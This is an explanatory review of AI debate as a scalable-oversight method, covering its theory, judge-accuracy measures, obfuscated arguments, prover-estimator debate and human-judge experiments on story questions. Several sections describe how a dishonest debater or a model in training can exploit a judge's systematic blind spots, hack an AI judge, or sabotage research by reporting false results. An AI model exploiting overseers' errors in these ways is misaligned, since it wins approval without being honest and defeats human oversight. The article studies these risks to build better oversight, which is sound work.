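# Non-expert humans and weak models as judges of AI debates

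## How AI debate works and what the judge has to do

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as the leading method for scalable oversight. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence about debate comes from theory and experiments.

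### Where human ratings run out

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This can work even for tasks the raters could not do themselves. Irving and colleagues gave the example of a robot doing a backflip, where anyone can see whether the robot landed on its feet, even though hardly anyone could work out the motor commands.

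When raters cannot check answers, training on their ratings teaches the model to produce whatever they happen to like. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, mention length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views as examples. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

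The difficulty remains when an AI model replaces the human rater, a technique called RLAIF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in training learns to exploit systematic errors in its AI judge, especially when the judge is weaker than the model. Judge hacking means winning a verdict through the judge's errors or biases instead of by being right.

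### The debate game

Debate helps the judge by adding a second system, as capable as the first, that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. The simplest version of the game has five parts.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
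5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge's verdicts then serve as the reward in training. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its answer directly, because it has learned which answers survive a challenge.

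All this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim is true, honesty is the best way to win and training should produce honest systems; otherwise, training should produce skilful liars. The paper proves a version of the claim for an idealised judge, but states that only experiments can settle whether it holds for any particular kind of question.

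"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of objections to its end, without surveying everything else that bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. The line is informative only if both debaters picked their strongest points. Similarly, one game between two Go professionals gives a beginner some evidence about which of them is better, because the beginner can count the score even without being able to assess the moves.

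In AI debate, the judge should give the win to a debater who shows that one of the opponent's arguments is misleading, even if that debater leaves the other arguments unanswered. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for points they fail to address. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find their rule unintuitive and would keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the debater who made it had been caught misleading the judge on a duller one. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it.

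### What a lay judge can check

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks whether a backup battery will keep the vaccine refrigerator running through a ten-hour power cut. The manager is a lay judge, a person without expert knowledge of the question. One AI debater, Alice, answers yes, and another, Bob, answers no.

Alice argues that a 12-volt, 100-amp-hour battery stores 1,200 watt-hours and that the refrigerator draws an average of 100 watts over the day, so the battery lasts twelve hours. Bob quotes the battery's manual, which tells owners never to run it below half its rated capacity. That leaves 600 watt-hours, enough for six hours. Alice answers that the refrigerator's compressor runs only half the time, so the true average is 50 watts and the battery still lasts twelve hours. Bob replies that Alice's 100 watts was already an average over the day, so Alice has counted the compressor's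 idle time twice.

The manager can check much of this. They can look for the quoted sentence in the manual and confirm that 600 divided by 100 is 6. They can also see, without knowing what a watt is, that Alice contradicted herself by giving two different averages for the same refrigerator. A sensible person would therefore give the win to Bob.

But the manager has also trusted that multiplying volts by amp-hours is the right calculation, that the 100-watt figure is accurate, and that Alice had no better reply. Alice in fact missed one. Manufacturers often set such limits to protect a battery's working life, so draining it further on one bad night may wear the battery without stopping the refrigerator. An electrician might have thought of that straight away, but the manager could have learned it only from Alice.

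Irving and colleagues extended the same idea to a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The two then narrow their disagreement to one small inference, and the judge checks its form without knowing what most of the words mean. The researchers expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking logic written in terms they don't understand.

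The judge needs some basis for choosing between the debaters' claims. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the limiting case of a coin toss that both debaters have seen and the judge never will. If one debater says heads and the other, equally fluent, says tails, the judge can't tell which is true, however long they argue.

### Consultancy, direct answering and a formula

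A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is with direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from debaters or an adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison within a single session. They asked each judge for an answer before the debate, to measure the judge's prior belief, and compared it with the judge's verdict afterwards.

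Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most versions, the judge can question the adviser before deciding. The experimenters assign the adviser a wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't infer which answer is right from the side the adviser takes. Michael and colleagues, who introduced this baseline, meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert deals with a single expert who may be lying.

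Assigning the adviser an answer is artificial, since an AI system left to itself would not defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer this baseline because debate then gets no credit for beating an adviser whom the experimenters forced to argue for a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that "consultancy" also has a stricter sense, in which the adviser is also trained to be as convincing as possible, making it a harder baseline to beat. A person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

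How often the adviser is right has a large effect on the judge's score. Call that share $q$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times a_{\text{right}} + (1 - q) \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, weight their judges' scores in the same way.

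A judge who always believes the adviser has $a_{\text{right}} = 1$ and $a_{\text{wrong}} = 0$, so accuracy equals $q$. This judge scores 50% when $q$ is 0.5 and 90% when $q$ is 0.9, without evaluating any answers. A more careful judge might accept 85% of right answers and catch 60% of wrong ones. This judge scores 72.5% at $q = 0.5$, far better than blind trust, but 82.5% at $q = 0.9$, which is worse. When $q$ is 0.9, there are so few wrong answers that the careful judge loses more by rejecting right answers than it gains by catching wrong ones. A judge who catches 60% of wrong answers at this $q$ beats blind trust only if it rejects fewer than 7% of right ones.

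This makes accuracy an awkward measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that oversight should instead be measured by the adviser's incentive to be honest. Let $p_T$ be the probability a judge gives to the adviser's answer when the adviser is arguing for the truth, and $p_F$ the probability when the adviser is arguing for a falsehood. Their measure is $\log p_T - \log p_F$. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it comes to about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so an adviser loses nothing by lying, even if the judge's accuracy is high. Debate experiments have still mostly reported accuracy, so it helps to know the value of $q$ behind each figure.

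### How experiments make the judge weaker

A test of debate also needs debaters with some advantage over the judge. In 2018 AI systems were mostly worse than people at the relevant tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, rather than relying on them to reason better. Michael and colleagues created this information gap with science-fiction stories, which the debaters read in full while the judge saw only the short passages that the debaters chose to quote.

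With a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters reason better or know more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, moved much of their testing to such problems, in fields including mathematics and logic. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, debate scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them. The type of gap matters when interpreting results, because a debater can help a judge who lacks information just by passing on the decisive sentence. When the judge already has all the evidence, any help has to come from better reasoning about it, which is closer to what someone overseeing a system cleverer than themselves would need.

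Many experiments ask judges which side they favour and how sure they are. Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches their results, so that they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Michael and colleagues encouraged calibration by scoring each judge with the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, while one who goes to 99% scores almost zero if right and about −6.6 if wrong.

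Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing debate and other oversight methods. Non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and researchers compare the non-experts' answers with the experts'. Researchers often use questions with known answers instead of experts, as Kenton and colleagues did.

### Why test people at all

Non-expert people and weak models stand in for future overseers. The non-experts represent human supervisors, who have limited time and attention and existing opinions. They range from university debaters who have not read the story being debated to strangers recruited online.

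Weaker models play two roles that are easy to confuse. Kenton and colleagues first used them as substitutes for people, because they are cheaper and allow faster experiments. They named a key uncertainty, which was whether humans could follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI. In their later work, the weak model represents an older AI model that supervises the training of its successor. It is then a small-scale version of the real overseer, so its failings matter whether or not people share them.

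Irving and Askell argued that work on AI cannot replace testing people, because debaters in training adapt to whatever judge they have. Debate can reach answers beyond the judge's own ability if the judge can follow arguments that he or she could never have invented, but if the judge welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice, debaters will learn to reinforce it with better-written arguments. Irving and Askell therefore described debate as an amplifier and guessed that it works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They did not know whether people are above that threshold, and they allowed that it might differ from question to question.

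Because the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge. The experimenter should know the true answer, the judge should not, and the false answer has to be plausible. Finding debaters who can lie well is harder, since experts in a subject may have had no practice at deceiving anyone about it. Skilled liars are needed because the experiment tests whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and an honest debater's victory over a poor liar is weak evidence of that. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether good judges can be identified in advance, whether training improves them, and whether groups judge better than individuals.

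Irving and Askell's own trials at OpenAI were informal. In one, on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about quantum computing, they let the judge interrupt with questions. The honest debater quoted a sentence from Wikipedia saying that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, and showed that the liar's did not. Every judge who read the transcript picked the right side, though Irving and Askell warned against treating the result as data.

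## What theory requires of the judge

Theorists have proved that a judge who can make only quick checks can settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, provided that two perfect debaters do the rest of the work. The judge has to get one small step right. Most of the later theory deals with imperfect debaters. Work on imperfect judges is much newer, and there is much less of it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

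The judge in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 proof is a machine that runs in polynomial time. Its running time may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube, but may not double with every added symbol. Alone, the judge can solve only problems in the class P. If a single adviser supplies a solution, the judge can also confirm answers to problems in NP, which may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, like a sudoku. Two perfect debaters let the judge decide problems in PSPACE, the class that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. There is usually no short proof of the answer, because a winning plan has to cover every reply the opponent might make.

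Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, sketch how this works. Suppose a computer would need $2^{100}$ steps to answer a question, which would keep today's fastest supercomputers busy for tens of thousands of years. Alice claims the computer would end on "yes", and she must also describe the state of its memory halfway through the run. If her answer is false, either the first half of the run does not lead to the state she described, or the second half does not lead from there to "yes". Bob names the faulty half, Alice describes the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so after 100 rounds only one step is left. The judge checks whether the state after that step follows from the state before it.

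The judge needs to know almost nothing about the run. But Alice has to know the state at every midpoint and Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, so the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes the last step is easy to judge. For a computer's memory that is true by construction, but an argument in English may not break into pieces that people can judge reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments by William Saunders and others in 2020 in which each participant saw only one step of an argument. Participants could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

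### How much the judge has to read

A long debate might still take more human time than anyone can spare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defined *debate query complexity*, the smallest total number of bits a judge must inspect in the debate and the question to be sure of deciding correctly.

Their basic method uses a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her account or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the gate and its inputs, and ignores everything else. For a problem $f$ that a circuit of $s$ gates can solve,

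$$\text{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3$$

With a million gates, the pointer takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23 in all.

The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can settle. The judge lets Alice write out how a long check of the whole debate would go and lets Bob point to a mistake in her account, instead of running the check. It follows that if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, some debate can settle it with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. (Formally, these problems are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each question length.) The judge can't do much better than that. A judge who reads only $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different places, so a problem that depends on all $n$ bits of the question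 needs at least $\log_2 n$. Choosing the places at random lowers this minimum by about three bits at most.

The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for a question a million bits long, but that is the minimum. If the checking procedure needed $10^{18}$ gates, the formula would give about 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

This theorem is hard to apply to a human judge because Alice can write out the judge's checking procedure only if everyone knows what it is. We have no circuit diagram of a person's judgment, and no useful one of a large language model's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose procedure is unknown as an open problem, along with whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

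### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limited debaters were a serious problem in practice. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debate with people as debaters and judges, on questions that included physics problems. Dishonest debaters could avoid refutation by changing a term's meaning between parts of an argument. The researchers added a rule called cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had seen only an earlier part of the debate and so couldn't adjust its definition to suit what came later.

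That helped against shifting definitions, but the experiments then exposed a problem the researchers didn't know how to fix. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that had a fatal flaw somewhere, even though each step looked plausible. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say where the argument failed. Barnes called these obfuscated arguments in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that obfuscation emerged naturally in those experiments, which suggests that debaters in training may come to use it too.

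Their example, taken from Barnes, concerns prime numbers. Suppose that $x$ is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that $x$ is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no fast way to find them is publicly known. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten ranges and asserts that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one assertion is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, Alice splits his chosen range into ten more. If only one of the ten ranges contains a factor each time, Bob has a one in a thousand chance of choosing correctly three rounds in a row, and a number this large would take hundreds of rounds.

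If the judge gave Bob the win whenever he said that a flaw exists but he can't find it, Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. The 2018 proof relied on the judge's ability to check the final step, but that ability doesn't help here because the debate never reaches the step that matters.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, even against a dishonest opponent with far more. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the method can get by with a single human judgement. But somebody still has to produce the full argument, whereas the original game was attractive because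 the debaters could skip everything that neither of them disputed. In a software project, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the debater defending the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, still narrows the dispute but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It gives the two debaters different jobs.

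1. Alice, the prover, says whether the original claim is true, and Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They break that subclaim down in the same way, until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer.

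After Bob's opening estimate, Alice earns reward only for correctly saying whether one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and she earns more for larger errors. To see why this defeats obfuscation, suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Unless Alice is lucky, she picks a true subclaim, where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she can gain almost nothing. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can produce them with somewhat more computation than she uses.

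Bob's extra computation stays modest only if Alice splits each claim into a small, fixed number of subclaims. His computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The method also has a price for honest provers. Bob can damage a sound argument by being sceptical about many of its parts, so Alice can rely on winning only if her conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of them. The paper calls this requirement *stability*. Suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of having the opposite answer from the true one. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, however those errors are arranged,

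$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means a robust argument. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with 100 links that all have to hold has a $\rho$ of 100, because one broken link, chosen at random, makes the argument fail even though each link has only a 1% chance of being the broken one. Long mathematical proofs are normally like this. Regrouping the links into pairs, and pairs of pairs, gives a $\rho$ of only 2 at each level, but these factors multiply as the debate descends, so the total is about the same.

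Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims she puts forward. If her only argument is delicate, the protocol rejects it even when she is right. This errs on the side of safety, but a lay judge would get no help with some questions that the AI can answer. An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the simpler probabilities above.

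The guarantee against dishonesty still held only on average over many questions, so it allowed failures on particular ones, and Bob's winning strategy still depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues removed both limitations in October 2026 with a simpler game. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win outright by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

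Suppose Alice says two thirds of the published papers in a field support her claim, but fewer than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from the papers she counts as support exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support her, one misdescribed paper could reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive. Bob can respond to either argument without knowing which papers she misdescribed.

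In a debate with $d$ levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that probability could be as low as 1 in 1,024, so being 99% sure of catching Alice could take roughly 4,700 runs, nearly all ending in a human judgement. Checking everything in a five-level argument with 99 subclaims at each split would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can consult but not look inside. Beating this limit would require exploiting some known structure in how people judge, though Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could go as far as reading the "code" behind a person's judgement.

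### Random and systematic error

All these proofs count the human's answer to the last small question as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. This is reasonable for studying the debaters, but it means the judge can never be wrong. Whether a real judge's mistakes on the last question matter depends on the kind of mistake.

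Take a judge who gets each step wrong 20% of the time at random, so that a fresh look at the same step might well go the other way. Asking five times and taking the majority gives an error rate of

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. Eleven independent tries bring it to about 1%. Random error costs time and money, but anyone with enough of both can make it as small as they like.

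A second judge seems far better, being wrong about only 20 of 1,000 possible steps, but is wrong about those 20 every time. This judge scores 98% on steps drawn at random. Asking five times doesn't help, because all five answers are the same. A dishonest debater can choose the steps that the judge gets wrong. One of the 20 might be the inference "a faulty valve would make the pressure drop; the pressure dropped; so the valve is faulty", which many people find convincing even though it ignores every other reason for a drop in pressure. Alice builds an argument for a false conclusion in which everything is true except an inference of this kind. Bob traces the argument to that flaw and shows it to the judge, who sees nothing wrong and gives Alice the win. If Alice can do this for every question, the judge will decide wrongly in every debate in which she is lying.

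A dishonest Bob has an even easier time, because he needs only one sound step that the judge wrongly rejects. If an honest argument has 100 steps, drawn at random from the 1,000, there is about an 87% chance that it includes at least one of the 20 the judge gets wrong. Alice can protect herself only by finding an argument that avoids those 20, so she must know the judge's blind spots as well as Bob does.

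Stability may make such attacks harder. In the game that Li and colleagues designed, a lying Alice often has to misstate many subclaims, and she would have to lead each one to a step that the judge gets wrong. That would be difficult if the judge's mistakes were few and unrelated. But people's mistakes are often related, and a single misconception about statistics could cause errors about a quarter of the papers in a field. In a real debate, unlike the formal game, Bob can also explain why the step is wrong. Only experiments can show whether people accept such explanations.

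*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error in a simpler setting, where a person checks the claims of a single AI. Its guarantee requires the user to supply two numbers for each check: how often the check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. If the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly 97% of the time in each round, a true claim survives five rounds about 86% of the time and twenty rounds only about 54%. The two error rates must hold however the conversation has gone, even if an adversary steered it. A judge's average score in an experiment can't establish that, since the judge with 20 blind spots averages 98% but has a worst-case accuracy of zero.

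### Judge hacking as a theoretical problem

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that researchers urgently need solutions. The danger grows as debaters become more capable, because they get better at finding the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues saw the same problem in training with an AI judge.

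Voudouris, Witte and Akata hold that the crucial quantity in a test of debate is the judge's worst-case performance over all the claims an adversary could steer the debate towards. Experimenters usually measure average performance instead. They pick the questions, assign the false answers and report how often judges are right. Carro and colleagues accept that their experiments, which used assigned statements, measure only average performance. The same is true of nearly every accuracy figure for human or model judges, so even a high one is weak evidence of how well a judge would do against a debater who is trying to find the judge's blind spots.

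Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries as one remedy. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If each of five jurors has a separate set of 20 blind spots, a step that fools one will seldom fool three. If all five share a misconception, the jury will be misled just as a single juror would be, and adding more jurors who share it won't help. The proposal therefore depends more on the jurors' diversity than on their number. It leaves open whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, how much weight their confidence deserves and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues have begun to collect evidence on these questions.

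Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, mention three common errors of judgement that they expect to distort human feedback on AI. *Anchoring* pulls people's numerical estimates towards a number they have recently seen, so a debater might gain by naming an extreme figure early. In *context effects*, an irrelevant extra option changes which of two others people prefer. People who *satisfice* stop looking once they find something good enough, which would help a debater whose argument seems sound until near the end. Psychologists have rarely studied these effects in people evaluating open-ended text, so nobody knows how large they would be in a debate.

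Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, make the broader case that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have barely examined it. They describe five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased judgement that shifts with context
- values that differ between people and remain contested
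- limited attention and throughput
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- verification that goes only as far as the supervisor's expertise

Debate theory mostly addresses the judge's limited attention and expertise. Because the debate narrows a dispute to one step, the judge does not have to read everything or know the whole subject. Narrowing does not by itself reduce the judge's bias, and it may make that bias more harmful because the entire verdict rests on one small judgement. Contested values are even harder to handle, since the proofs assume that the last question has a right answer.

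### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the agent stays honest while in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

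The judge matters most to the step from good debating to honesty. In the safety case sketch, debate solves *outer alignment*, which means that training rewards what the developers actually want, but only together with "exploration guarantees", a solution to obfuscated arguments and "good human input". An exploration guarantee is some assurance that the models tried enough strategies in training not to have missed a much better one. Prover-estimator debate and the game of Li and colleagues partly address obfuscation. The argument assumes good human input. If people's judgements contain errors that a debater can exploit, a model can become excellent at debate without becoming honest, and this part of the safety case fails. It fails even if occasional errors are tolerable in use, because a model that has learned a judge's blind spots can repeatedly fail in the same direction.

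The forum essay *Can we trust the judge* describes one safeguard from the safety case, holding Alice fixed and training Bob against her so that Bob learns to uncover flaws a human judge might miss. This should help when the judge overlooks a flaw, but it can't help when Bob has already pointed out the flaw and the judge doesn't recognise it. The essay proposes using methods from cognitive science in debate experiments to study systematic human error directly.

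### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky is a writer who has long argued that people are likely to lose control of advanced AI. Irving is the lead author of the 2018 debate paper and now chief scientist of Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying early on that he expected neither current human institutions nor anything close to them to be able to align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

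In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback also learns their errors. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, for the same reason that asking the judge with 20 blind spots five times doesn't. Irving shares much of this diagnosis. He co-wrote both the safety case, which makes good human input an explicit condition, and *AI alignment is a human problem*, which lists biased judgement first among its bottlenecks. But that paper treats the weaknesses of human supervision as problems for the cognitive and social sciences to research, on the view that methods such as debate can amplify human judgement and keep it reliable. Yudkowsky's position implies that this research would have to succeed against systems that are better than the researchers at finding the remaining errors. The theorems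 can't settle the disagreement because they take the judge's reliability as given.

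## Human judges who cannot see the source text

Four studies from 2022 to 2024 tested people as judges on questions about short stories that the debaters had read. Debate did not help the judges in the first two studies but did in the last two, including when AI models replaced the human debaters. All four took their questions from the same dataset, which makes it easier to work out why their results differ.

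### Hard questions about long stories

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read long texts and write multiple-choice questions about them. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and most are science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. One group of readers answered the questions with unlimited time, while another had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, about half of the 6,737, form a subset called HARD. When new readers answered the HARD questions with unlimited time, their majority vote was correct on 89% of them.

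One question about the story *The Cool War* is why a Russian spy named Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and a tempting wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Each question has four options, but the debate experiments kept only the right one and a tempting wrong one, so random guessing is right half the time.

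The stories suit debate experiments because almost nobody knows them, their questions have agreed answers, and anyone can become an expert on one by reading for half an hour. Julian Michael, who led the third of the four studies, explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that reading the story stands in for expertise.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned ten cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and fifty cents when a judge chose a wrong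 answer they had defended. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

These judges could open the story for only 90 seconds. They had either the story alone, the story and the extracts that the two writers had picked, or the story, the extracts and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these questions, the judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. They also did best with the extracts and no arguments on the remaining questions.

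Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither could point out flaws in the other's case. In addition, 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Lack of time seems a weaker explanation, since most judges answered before the 90-second limit and varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot.

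Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added rebuttals, in which ten new writers attacked the existing arguments using further extracts. The researchers tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the best 16 and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payments at first made answering worthwhile only if they were at least 60% sure. This threshold later rose to 75%.

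| After arguments and rebuttals | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth answering at 60% sure: extracts only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Worth answering at 60% sure: extracts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Worth answering at 75% sure: extracts only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Worth answering at 75% sure: extracts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy under either payment scheme. Bad writing probably doesn't explain this, because two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might even harm accuracy on reading questions when judges have little reason to abstain, though they thought it could still help with highly technical tasks.

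### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Nineteen people at New York University served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the debating team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The study used only HARD questions and left out any that readers with no time limit thought could be answered from a sentence or two.

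The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer. The two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then took turns. After each round the judge could comment and ask questions, and then chose whether to continue or stop. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation. The website highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine, but everything else a debater wrote could be false. In consultancy, the single adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn, so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

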